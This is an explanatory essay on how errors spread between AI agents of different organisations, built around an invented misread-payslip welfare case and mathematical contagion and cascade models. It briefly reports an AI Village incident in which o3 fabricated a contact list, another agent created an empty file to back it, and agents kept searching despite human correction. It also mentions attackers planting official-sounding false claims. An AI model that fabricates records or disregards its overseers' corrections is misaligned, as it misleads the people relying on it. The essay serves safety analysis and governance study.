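# How AI agents of different organisations can amplify each other's errors

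## What it means for AI agents to amplify each other's errors

An AI agent is software built on a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a database or an email account, and observes the result before planning the next step, without a person approving each one. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one of them can affect the information another has or the actions it takes. Organisations have begun to give agents clerical and analytical work, and the output of one organisation's agent, including any mistakes, can become the input of another's. The receiving agent may correct a mistake, drop it, or treat it as fact and build on it. Researchers in AI safety and governance study when each of these happens, and who can stop an error once it has left the organisation where it began.

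### A misread payslip

In an invented example, a low-paid warehouse worker claims an income supplement from a benefits agency. In March her employer makes a one-off payment of 2,400 euros in overdue holiday pay. The agency's AI agent, checking that month's payroll records, mistakes the payment for a regular monthly wage, finds that it doesn't match the income she declared, and marks her file "high risk". A housing agency subscribes to the benefits agency's list of risk markers, so its agent receives the label without the payslip, the reason or the date. It moves her application for a flat out of the fast queue and enters "high risk" in its own register. Some weeks later, a police analyst working on a fraud inquiry asks an agent for background on everyone who ever shared an address with a suspect, which includes her. The agent searches both registers, finds the marker in each, and reports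 that two agencies agree she is high risk.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. Here the principals are the two agencies and the police force. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a result, request or record to another. The marker is handed off three times, once from benefits to housing and once from each register to the police.

An error is a claim or decision that is wrong in a given case, such as the benefits agent's misreading of a lump sum as a wage. Bias is a systematic tilt in errors or outcomes against or towards a group or view. If the agent misreads every lump sum this way, and shift workers receive them more often than salaried staff, shift workers will get most of the false markers, and the tilt may grow as more systems become involved. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that small unfairnesses in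 separate systems can compound when each treats the same people a little worse.

The fault is harder to find after the first step. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of error cascades among agents, separates factuality errors, which introduce incorrect content, from faithfulness errors, where an agent's claim contradicts or goes beyond the evidence it cites. Only the benefits agent makes a faithfulness error, because the payslip does not support its conclusion. The housing agent copies the label correctly, and the police agent's sentence is literally true, since both registers contain the marker. A supervisor who compared each agent's output with its own input would find a fault only at the first step.

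Misread observations may also take longer to surface than fabricated facts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed runs of multi-agent systems from the step where a fault entered to the step where it became visible. In one collection of such runs, the median distance was 5 steps for a fabricated fact and 8.5 for a misread observation. Only 10 runs involved a misread observation, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

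### Spread, confidence and harm

Amplifying an error can mean that more agents hold it, that they hold it more confidently, or that it causes more harm.

*From Spark to Fire* defines an error as propagating when another agent adopts it, and uses coverage, S(t), to measure how much of the system has adopted it by round t. The agents reach false consensus when S(t) rises above a preset threshold τ, between 0 and 1, and stays there for a fixed number of rounds, which distinguishes lasting agreement from a passing fluctuation. If coverage is the share of agents that carry the marker, it rises in the invented case from one third to two thirds to one. With a threshold of one half, coverage passes the threshold at the housing agency, before the police become involved.

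Confidence can rise without new evidence. The benefits agent had one misread document. The police agent has traces of that document in two places, and the analyst mistakes them for corroboration. The effect can reinforce itself when agents discuss a question and vote. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes agents shifting towards the apparent majority, which makes that majority look stronger to the remaining agents.

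The harm depends on what each organisation does with the error. At the benefits agency, the marker delays a payment. At the housing agency, the woman may lose a flat because of it, and the police link her name to a crime.

An error that spreads further does not always do more harm. A misspelt middle name may spread through twenty registers and hurt nobody, while a single agent that acts on a wrong marker can leave someone without a home. A researcher who counts wrong answers along a chain of agents therefore learns little about how much harm they do.

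The opposite of amplification is attenuation, in which later agents correct or drop the error. If the housing agent had asked for the income record, the error could have ended at the first handoff. Instead, each agent accepts the earlier agent's error as valid input. Such a chain is called an error cascade.

A cascade can also become a feedback loop. If the benefits agent finds a police inquiry on file at the next review, it has a new reason to keep the marker, even though its own mistake led to the inquiry. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a typology of emergent behaviour in which a loop usually settles if it carries both reinforcing and inhibiting signals, and becomes unstable if it carries only one sort. An appeal or a correction notice would be an inhibiting signal here, but a list containing only risk markers has no place to record either.

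### From one claimant to a systemic risk

Wrongly marking one claimant is an injustice, but it is hardly a systemic risk. The term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system. Banks lend to one another, so the failure of one can bring down others that looked sound on their own. Darius and colleagues, of the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute in Berlin, apply the idea to socio-technical systems, meaning people and technology organised to produce a particular result. They define a systemic risk as the risk of an event that significantly impairs such a system or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods.

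The damage can be sudden, as when a fault in an AI-controlled power grid blacks out a region, or gradual, as with political polarisation through social media. False markers would cause gradual damage. The invented case would become systemic if the same misreading affected everyone in a country who receives back pay, and if housing offices, police forces and perhaps lenders all used the resulting list. Model monoculture, in which many organisations use the same or closely related models, would make this more likely, because even a second agent that looked at the payslip might misread it in the same way.

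Darius and colleagues offer this as a working definition and do not say how large a "large part" must be. They also hold that systemic risks depend on the domain, since each domain has its own pattern of interaction. Findings about banks or power grids should therefore be applied to welfare offices with caution. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for risks tied to the most capable general-purpose models.

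### What changes at an organisational boundary

Inside one organisation, an engineer who doubts a marker can open the payslip, read the agent's logs, rerun the model and withdraw every copy of the marker. Most of this is not possible between organisations. One reason is what Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, call cross-organisational opacity. The receiver cannot inspect how the other organisation designed and configured its agent or what state the agent was in, and neither organisation can see the other's logs and monitoring. The housing agency cannot see that the marker is based on a single payslip, or tell whether the benefits agency runs the same model as its own. When something goes wrong, investigators may be unable to combine the two organisations' records.

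The other reason is that an organisation cannot take back data or commitments on its own after giving them to another. The benefits agency may correct its file within a day, but it cannot delete the entry in the housing register or recover a flat that has gone to another tenant. It has to rely on cooperation, a contract or the courts, and these work far more slowly than the agents do.

Words can also change meaning as they pass between organisations. Reid and colleagues give the example of fields labelled "deadline" or "authorised", which two organisations may fill in identically but understand differently. "High risk" is a worse case, because a benefits office may mean a risk of overpayment, while a landlord will think of unpaid rent and a police analyst of crime. A shared data format does not help if the parties never agreed on what the field means.

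A boundary between organisations could also protect against errors, because a separate organisation may have its own data, a different model and its own reasons to check. Hammond and colleagues accept that designers could make multi-agent systems more robust than single agents. But these differences only help if someone uses them to check claims, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found no agent that re-checked a peer's factual claim on its own initiative.

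Human officials also pass on each other's mistakes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in a summary also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, acknowledges that none of the failures is entirely new. It says agents change the speed and scale of these failures and the number of chances for a person to step in.

How much anyone can do about an error depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

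Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them, but this does not prevent every error. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When another agent was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. A person eventually ended the search and the operator later banned o3, both of which were possible because one operator ran the platform.

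Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules for obligations, liability and disputes, and they use common infrastructure such as message formats and identity checks. Reid and colleagues compare this with civil aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators but is still routine because an international body sets a framework for both. Open environments, the remaining tier, have no central authority. Agents there may not be able to establish who owns their counterparties, so distrust is the sensible default.

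The invented agencies are in the federated tier if a data-sharing agreement covers the markers. It makes little difference that they all belong to one state, because "organisation" in this scheme can mean any unit with its own governing authority, even a division or a team. The tier can also change without anyone deciding that it should. For example, if the claimant uses a personal AI assistant to file her papers, she adds an agent that no agency governs to the system.

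Researchers developed this question within about eighteen months. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues, more than forty researchers brought together by the Cooperative AI Foundation, published a broad taxonomy of multi-agent risks that listed the propagation of errors under "network effects". That July the Gradient Institute's Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined agents within a single organisation. They argued that agents that are each safe need not be safe as a group, and left separately governed agents to future work. In December 2025 Darius and colleagues focused on society-wide consequences and worked through two scenarios, one on electricity grids and one on social welfare. In August 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the Gradient Institute's study of separately governed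 agents as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

### Accidents, attacks and price collusion

Attacks and price collusion occur through the same channels as accidental errors but need separate treatment. In an attack, someone plants a false record or hidden instruction for agents to pass on, and can change tactics when a defence works. In price collusion, agents that set prices for competing sellers settle on prices above the competitive level. The sellers profit at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to look for the problem. With an accidental error, nobody planned the outcome, and better information will often be enough to correct it, though an agency that saves money through wrongful refusals has less reason to look for them.

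The distinction between a mistake and a deliberate lie is clear in theory, but an agent that receives false information may struggle to make it. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outside observer cannot tell whether a false "not provided" is a mistake or a lie without the logs of the system that produced it. Hammond and colleagues write that classifying every failure as misuse or accident misses those that arise because many systems fail together.

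### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can identify the conditions under which an error grows or dies out, given assumptions about how agents respond. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a model that uses the observed responses of single agents to errors to make a prediction for the whole system. In tests the model captured the relative strength of propagation, which helps a designer choose between two arrangements but does not predict how many claimants will receive a false marker. Hammond and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty that simulations must be both faithful enough to predict real behaviour and simple enough to analyse.

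In a laboratory experiment, researchers can plant the error themselves and know the right answer, so they can trace what follows back to its cause, but the tasks are simplified and the runs are short. Reid and colleagues focused their 2025 study on validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure and whether its results match real outcomes. In their 2026 study, they still found a wide gap between what organisations test before deployment and what happens afterwards. The gap is wider when a system spans several organisations, because no organisation can test a system when part of it belongs to someone else.

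Public records from welfare, policing and the news show how institutions handle actual errors, with consequences that no experiment could ethically produce. Most of the welfare and policing record concerns automated decision systems, older rule-based or statistical software that scores or decides cases, and the officials who acted on the scores. It is good evidence of how an office handles a wrong marker from elsewhere, but not of how often a language-model agent would misread the payslip or query the label. There are few direct records of agents handling errors passed between organisations, partly because connecting agents in this way is new. Reid and colleagues consulted companies for their 2026 study and found that few had deliberately connected agents even across their own departments. Incident databases mostly record dramatic failures that have already become public, so they are unlikely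 to include a quietly copied marker.

Scenario studies such as the two by Darius and colleagues lay out, step by step, what would have to happen for a harm to arise, so critics can point to any step that seems implausible. These studies can reveal a danger before there is any record of it. They do not estimate its probability, although Darius and colleagues describe risk, in the technical sense, as involving both probability and impact.

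## Models of how an error spreads from agent to agent

### Errors along a chain

Suppose n agents handle a case one after another, each gets its own step right with probability p, and none corrects another's work. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability that every step is right is pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and ten agents, this is about 0.60, so about four cases in ten contain an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates that at p = 0.99 the probability falls below one half at 69 steps.

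*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small increases in p also have a large effect under this formula. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the number of steps after which half the cases are still free of error, from about 69 to about 138.

Language models do not fit the assumptions well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that their accuracy changes over a long task, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its later accuracy. It also cites figures for GPT-4 as a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap. The formula also leaves out correction, which can make a chain much more reliable than pⁿ suggests.

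### When receivers correct some errors

Let x be the share of cases that are already wrong when they reach an agent. The agent corrects an inherited error with probability q and spoils a correct case with probability e. The share of wrong cases it passes on is

x′ = (1 − q)x + e(1 − x)

The first term represents the errors that survive and the second represents new ones. The share stops changing when corrections and new errors balance, at x = e/(e + q).

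If e and q are both 0.05, the share of wrong cases in the chain settles at half, whatever it was at the start. If q rises to 0.5 while e stays at 0.05, the share settles at about 9%.

This second chain amplifies errors, in the sense of raising the share of wrong cases, only when that share is low at the start. If 30% of the cases are wrong at the start, the first three receivers bring the share down to 18.5%, 13.3% and 11.0%. If only 2% are wrong, the first two of the same receivers raise the share to 5.9% and 7.7%.

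*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. The researchers tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round of revision, and the predicted curve closely matched the results of five actual rounds. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still converged on the same value. In each round the model received the original question and only its latest answer. A receiving agent likewise gets only the latest record, but if that record is a bare "high risk" label, the agent does not have the original question.

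Whether revision raises or lowers a model's error rate depends partly on where that rate starts. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often models repaired or spoiled their answers in a single round of revision. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short texts, repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its correct ones, and its error rate rose from 10.7% to 11.8%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, working on school arithmetic, also repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its correct ones, yet its error rate fell from 82.6% to 57.0%. With these rates, the formula gives settling levels of about 13.5% for the 70B model and 35% for the 8B model. The 70B model's error rate rose because it started below its settling level, while the 8B model's fell because it started far above.

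Telling an agent to be more sceptical does not necessarily help. Zhang compared five instructions on eleven models and found that more forceful requests to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. In the formula, such an instruction raises both e and q, and the settling level depends on their ratio.

### Contagion in a network

In a chain, each agent receives messages from one other agent, but many real agents read messages from several others over repeated rounds. *From Spark to Fire*, by Yizhe Xie and colleagues at the City University of Macau, covers this case with a contagion model, which uses mathematics from epidemiology to track a single false claim.

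The model starts with a graph of who reads whom. A link runs from agent j to agent i if j's output becomes part of the text that i works from. Each agent has a probability sᵢ(t) of holding the claim in round t, and the average of these probabilities is the coverage S(t). In every round, each agent that holds the claim has one chance to pass it to each of its readers, and succeeds with probability β, the transmission rate. An agent that reads two holders escapes only if both attempts fail. With β = 0.4 it adopts the claim with probability 0.64, compared with 0.4 if it reads one. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate, which combines forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. Together these give

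sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over the agents that i reads. The recovery rate does the work that q did in the chain. There is no equivalent of e, because the claim enters once and no agent invents it again.

While few agents hold the claim, coverage grows by a factor of roughly 1 − δ + βρ per round, so the claim spreads if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. In the long run, each extra handoff multiplies the number of routes a message could take through the network by ρ. If five agents all read one another, every message can go to four others, so the radius is 4. In a star of five agents, the hub reaches four agents but each of them reaches only the hub, so the number of routes multiplies by four every two handoffs and the radius is 2.

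Xie and colleagues estimated the rates by giving one of five agents a random codeword and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran twenty trials for each layout. The table gives their fitted rates and final coverage, along with the radius and growth margin that follow from each layout.

| Layout | β | δ | Radius ρ | Margin βρ − δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
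| Layered (one-way chain) | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with random return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on the links drawn | depends on the links drawn | 82% |
| Mesh (everyone reads everyone) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.46 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but matching four rounds by adjusting two numbers is not a demanding test. The procedure gives every agent the same starting probability, so it ignores where the codeword entered. A codeword makes no claim that an agent could doubt, so the fitted β measures how reliably agents repeat text. Agents may be more careful about repeating a claim about someone's income.

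### Tests on six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of one agent in teams of three or four, built with six common software frameworks. In five of the frameworks every agent eventually adopted the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. Because models generally treat standing instructions as authoritative, the experiment shows what happens after an error has entered a team, but not how often an agent would make or accept such a mistake unprompted.

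In the two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted in an outlying agent reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. By analogy, a false marker would do more harm in a register that every agency reads than in the files of one local office.

The researchers also argue that late corrections are harder because later work builds on the error. They cite a rise in polluted work from 1.0 to 3.9 rounds when they moved the intervention from step 2 to step 6. Polluted work would rise with delay in almost any system, so this increase does not show that agents resist a late correction.

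In a separate experiment, they found that attackers could exploit the same channels by making a false claim sound official or urgent.

### A layer that tracks claims

As a defence, Xie and colleagues built software that intercepts each message before the next agent reads it. The software splits the message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It lets confirmed claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the evidence. It has three modes for handling uncertain claims. The least strict mode forwards them with a warning, the middle one checks those from influential agents, and the strictest checks them all.

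On average, the layer kept a planted claim out of the final result in 89% of runs in its least strict mode, 93% in the middle mode and 94% in the strictest. Agents reviewing only their own messages kept it out in 32%. In one setting with LangGraph, however, the least strict mode succeeded in only 58% of runs. The strictest mode used about 58,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each task completed safely, compared with 21,000 for the least strict mode and 13,000 for self-review.

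Blocking bad claims was essential. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the step that holds back or returns those claims, only 3% of runs ended without the error, about the same as with no defence.

The layer needs access to every message, and in these tests it could check claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built. If the agents belonged to a benefits agency and a police force, someone would need permission to read both organisations' messages. The closest equivalent to that knowledge base for checking a claim about one woman's wages would be her payslip.

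### Where the growth condition fails

A strictly one-way chain has no route longer than the chain itself, so its spectral radius is zero. The condition βρ > δ can then never hold, whatever the transmission rate, so it cannot be used to predict the danger. Yet the codeword reached 92% coverage in the one-way layout. In the framework tests, LangChain and MetaGPT also pass information forwards only and so have a radius of zero, but the outdated notice reached 89% and 100% of their agents respectively.

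Xie and colleagues do not discuss this. They report growth margins for a star and a mesh but not for a chain. They do caution in general terms that their indicator is "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor".

The condition for growth can be met even when an error spreads little. With the tracking layer on, the fitted margins for the star and the mesh remained positive, between 0.07 and 0.15, so an error should still have grown. Final coverage was only 4% to 18%, probably because such slow growth has little effect in a short run.

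The condition fails on chains because it concerns whether an error can sustain itself. Without a loop, an error eventually dies out, but it may do damage first. Suppose the benefits agency starts with a false marker, the housing agency reads its list, β is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. Xie's equation then gives the housing agency a 30% chance of holding the marker after one round and a peak of about 62% after six. The chance is still about 50% after fifteen rounds, by which time the flat may have gone to someone else.

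Other threshold models have similar limits. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes the strength of each agent's influence in the matrix and sets the critical boundary at a radius of one. A one-way chain stays below that boundary unless agents reinforce their own errors. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, state their threshold under the usual condition that every agent can reach every other. A one-way chain does not meet that condition.

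For a workflow with a definite end, adding up the effects along every path makes more sense, as *From Local Errors to System Failures* does. Its method runs each agent with and without an error in its input and scores the change in its output from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path and adds the products. In the payslip case, the police read both the benefits register and the housing register. If every handoff preserves 80% of an error's size, the direct route from benefits contributes 0.8 and the route through housing contributes 0.64. The total is 1.44, so the error grows even though the network contains no loop.

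This method needs no condition on the spectral radius and allows each agent to respond differently. Across three base models, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression that ignored the intermediate steps. The method requires about a hundred measurements per agent, which another organisation may not permit.

### What a return link changes

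If the benefits agency also reads the housing register, the two agencies form a loop, a message can circulate indefinitely, and the spectral radius rises from zero to one. In general, the radius is zero in a network without loops, one if there are loops but none overlap, and greater than one if any overlap, according to a theorem in *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026).

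With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 as before, the condition now holds, and the false marker no longer fades after its peak. Each agency corrects its own file as often as before, but the two keep reinfecting each other, so the probability that each holds the marker settles at two thirds.

If the police send their findings back to the benefits agency instead, this creates two overlapping loops, one direct and one through housing, and the radius is about 1.32. A loop can also run through data rather than messages between agents, as when police patrols produce the crime records that guide later patrols.

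A return link may make little difference in a short run. In Xie's trials, the layout with random return links ended with 82% coverage, against 92% for the one-way chain. Over five rounds, the outcome depends on whether the error gets through at all, while a loop mainly affects how long the error lasts.

Research on epidemics supports the general pattern. Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, found that the spectral radius falls as more of a network's links run one way. *Directionality reduces the impact of epidemics in multilayer networks* (2019) reports that a layered system is more resilient when the links between its layers are one-way. The most worrying result for organisations, from *Epidemic spreading on interconnected networks* (2012), is that a contagion can persist in two connected networks even when neither could sustain it alone and only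 a few links join them. If the same holds for agents, errors could die out when two organisations each test their own system, but persist once the systems are connected.

Cutting links also leaves agents with fewer independent answers to compare. Niu and colleagues consider a network of 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and decide by majority vote. Each agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. If agents readily adopt errors, any network with that many links is above the contagion threshold. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which may not be true of agents built on the same model.

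Extra links matter less if each sender has a fixed amount of attention to divide, because each added recipient weakens the sender's other links. Niu and colleagues prove that, in this case, the threshold does not depend on the number of links if all agents are equally susceptible. Automated records probably don't work this way, since sending a marker to a tenth agency does not make the first nine copies less persuasive.

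The same researchers ran a small test with six copies of the model grok-4.3. The average number of immediate neighbours that accepted a planted error rose from 0.67 to 1.67 as each agent's links increased from two to five. A third of the exposed neighbours accepted the error in every layout, so the increase came entirely from wider exposure. The model had been given reliability scores for each report and followed them in all 420 decisions. The test confirms the mechanism but does not show how readily agents accept errors without such scores.

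### What the models leave out

Xie's model gives every agent the same β and δ, whereas organisations differ in how carefully they check. Average rates can be misleading because the order of organisations in a chain matters. Suppose half of all cases start out wrong and pass through ten organisations, each of which spoils 5% of the correct cases it receives. Nine of them correct 5% of the errors they receive, and one careful organisation corrects 90%. If the careful organisation comes last, 7.5% of cases leave the chain wrong. If it comes first, about a third do, because the other nine introduce new errors. Niu and colleagues allow each agent its own rates and distinguish rejecting a claim before passing it on from correcting it afterwards. Applying their model would still require measuring those rates inside each organisation.

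Agencies also change their links when they sign agreements, replace suppliers or open a register to a new user. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the threshold for a network that changes over time requires a different matrix from the fixed table of links. A radius calculated when two agencies first connect may be out of date within months, and one new return link is enough to raise it from zero to one.

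Finally, coverage does not measure harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* comes closer to representing harm with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In an example with invented numbers, at each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 0.05. Without recovery, the chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps is about 0.1. If a contaminated run recovers with probability 0.25 per step, that chance rises to about 0.6. Unlike the correction formula, this model includes harm that no later correction can undo, such as the loss of the flat.

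## Why agreement between agencies can be one error counted several times

In the payslip case, two agencies marked the claimant as high risk, but one had copied the other, so the second marker added no evidence against her. Their agreement would have been good evidence if each had checked her separately.

### Three flags on one claimant

Suppose that 1% of claimants commit fraud, and that an agency's check flags 80% of fraudulent claimants and 10% of honest ones. These rates are invented for illustration. Among 10,000 claimants, the check flags 80 of the 100 who commit fraud and 990 of the 9,900 who are honest, or 1,070 people in all. The probability that a flagged claimant has committed fraud is therefore 80/1,070, or about 7.5%.

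The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. Before the check, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. A fraudulent claimant is eight times as likely to get a flag as an honest one, so a flag multiplies the odds by eight, giving 8 to 99. Statisticians call this factor of eight the likelihood ratio.

If a second agency runs an independent check of the same quality and also flags the claimant, the odds rise to 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. A third independent flag raises the odds to 512 to 99, or about 84%.

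Now suppose the second and third agencies copied the first flag. They would have copied it whether the claimant was honest or not, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of one and the probability of fraud stays at 7.5%. All 1,070 flagged claimants now have three flags. An investigator who believed the 84% figure would expect to find about 900 cases of fraud among them, but there are only 80.

Here, "independent" means that among honest claimants, a false flag from one agency does not make a false flag from another more likely, and that the same holds for correct flags among fraudulent claimants. Partial copying breaks this condition too. If the second agency copies the first agency's flag in a random half of cases and runs its own check in the rest, its flag multiplies the odds of fraud by only 1.6, which raises the probability to 12%. A flag from an independent check would raise it to 39%.

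Three flags can be weaker evidence than one. Suppose each agency runs its own check, but all three misread back pay in the same way, so the same 990 honest claimants get a flag from each. If the agencies detect fraud independently, only about 51 of the 100 fraudulent claimants get all three flags. The probability of fraud for someone with three flags is then 51 in 1,041, or 4.9%. An analyst who selected these files as the surest cases would have a list with a smaller share of fraudulent claimants than any single agency's list.

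### Information cascades

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when each member reasons correctly from what the others did. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better, by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person infers that the first person's tip favoured A. It cancels her own tip, so she goes by the initial odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

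Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define such a cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on their private information. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p and sees what earlier people decided, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced chooses at random. If the first two people make the same choice, everyone after them follows it. If they differ, the process starts again with the next two. The probability that the group eventually settles on the wrong choice is

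(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

When people choose one after another and can see earlier choices, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, they settle on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. A majority vote of eleven people with equally accurate signals, each voting without seeing the others' votes, would be wrong only 8% of the time.

Once a cascade has started, further matching choices add no evidence. At p = 0.7, two matching choices justify 75% confidence, and that figure stays the same even if a thousand more people make the same choice.

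Bikhchandani and his co-authors also describe a paper rejected by one journal after another as each referee learns of the earlier rejections. Only rejections can build up, because the first acceptance ends the search. The same is true for someone looking for a flat, whose record may eventually include several refusals based on little more than the first.

In these models, a cascade persists because people pass on decisions without the evidence behind them. If later people could see the earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary signals would reverse the mistake. Banerjee adds that a group may do better if its first few members decide without seeing what the others chose. Cascades are also fragile because little evidence supports them.

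### Counting the same information twice

People in these models know who decided before them and what each could see, but an agency that reads a shared register often knows neither. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) study persuasion bias, the failure to allow for repetition in what one hears. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

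In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) tested the idea in a laboratory and found that influence also depended on listening to many others. If agencies behave similarly, a register that collects and distributes markers widely would have the most influence. Both works concern people, so separate experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents conform in the same way.

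Engineers call the same problem double counting. It arises when robots or sensors merge their estimates of, say, a vehicle's position. *State Estimation* (2026) describes a circular form in which two robots repeatedly send each other their latest estimate and merge it with their own as if the two estimates were independent.

False confidence can grow quickly when two robots keep merging each other's estimates. Engineers measure precision as one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, and merging two independent estimates adds their precisions. Suppose robots A and B each start with one independent measurement of precision 1. A sends its estimate to B, which correctly arrives at 2. B sends the result back, and A adds its own 1 to reach 3, counting that measurement twice. Further messages raise the claimed precision to 5, 8, 13 and, after six messages in total, 21, although the two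 measurements justify only 2. The feedback loop between the benefits marker and the police inquiry involves the same mistake.

The robots could avoid this by tracking what each estimate already contains. But *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that in a large network of vehicles, it soon becomes impossible to know which sensor supplied what. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots exchange new information where possible, rather than estimates that already combine old and new. It also warns that two robots' estimates can be correlated because they rely on the same map, even if neither robot has copied the other.

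In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a cautious method for merging estimates when nobody knows how they depend on each other. It is called covariance intersection. For a single quantity, with error variances P₁ and P₂, the merged variance P satisfies

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

where the weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and is usually chosen to make P as small as possible. Merging the estimates as independent would give both a full weight of 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so repeated information cannot create extra precision. As Forsling and his co-authors explain, the merged variance never understates the real uncertainty, whatever the correlation, as long as the original variances do not.

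A drawback of covariance intersection is that it can waste good evidence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) shows that when two independent estimates each have variance 1, the method gives a merged variance of 1, although it should be one half. If the variances are 1 and 4, the method keeps the better estimate and discards the other. It works best when the estimates are precise about different things, such as a vehicle's position along a road and its position across it.

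A yes-or-no flag has no variance, but the same caution can apply to it. If three flags share a total weight of 1, together they multiply the odds of fraud by eight just once, and the probability stays at 7.5%. That is correct if the flags are copies of one another, but far too low if they come from independent checks. An agency deciding whether to stop someone's benefits may prefer an estimate that is too low to one that is too high. But no such rule can help if the first agency was overconfident. If the benefits agent reports its misreading of the payslip as near certain, the merged result will also be too certain.

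### Separate checks with similar mistakes

Agencies can make the same mistake without exchanging any messages. They may buy the same payroll data, hire the same software vendor or use the same language model.

Suppose n judgements are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of r. Averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent judgements would:

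n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0.4, ten judgements are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judgements hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent ones cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here. At this correlation, the 16 neighbours that each agent needed in Niu and colleagues' calculation would be worth only about 2.3 independent ones.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured such correlations in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 68% of the time, which is not meaningfully different from a single copy's 70%. Using forty copies didn't help either. The correlation between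 models from different families was 0.40. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may have made the models err together more than they would on other tasks.

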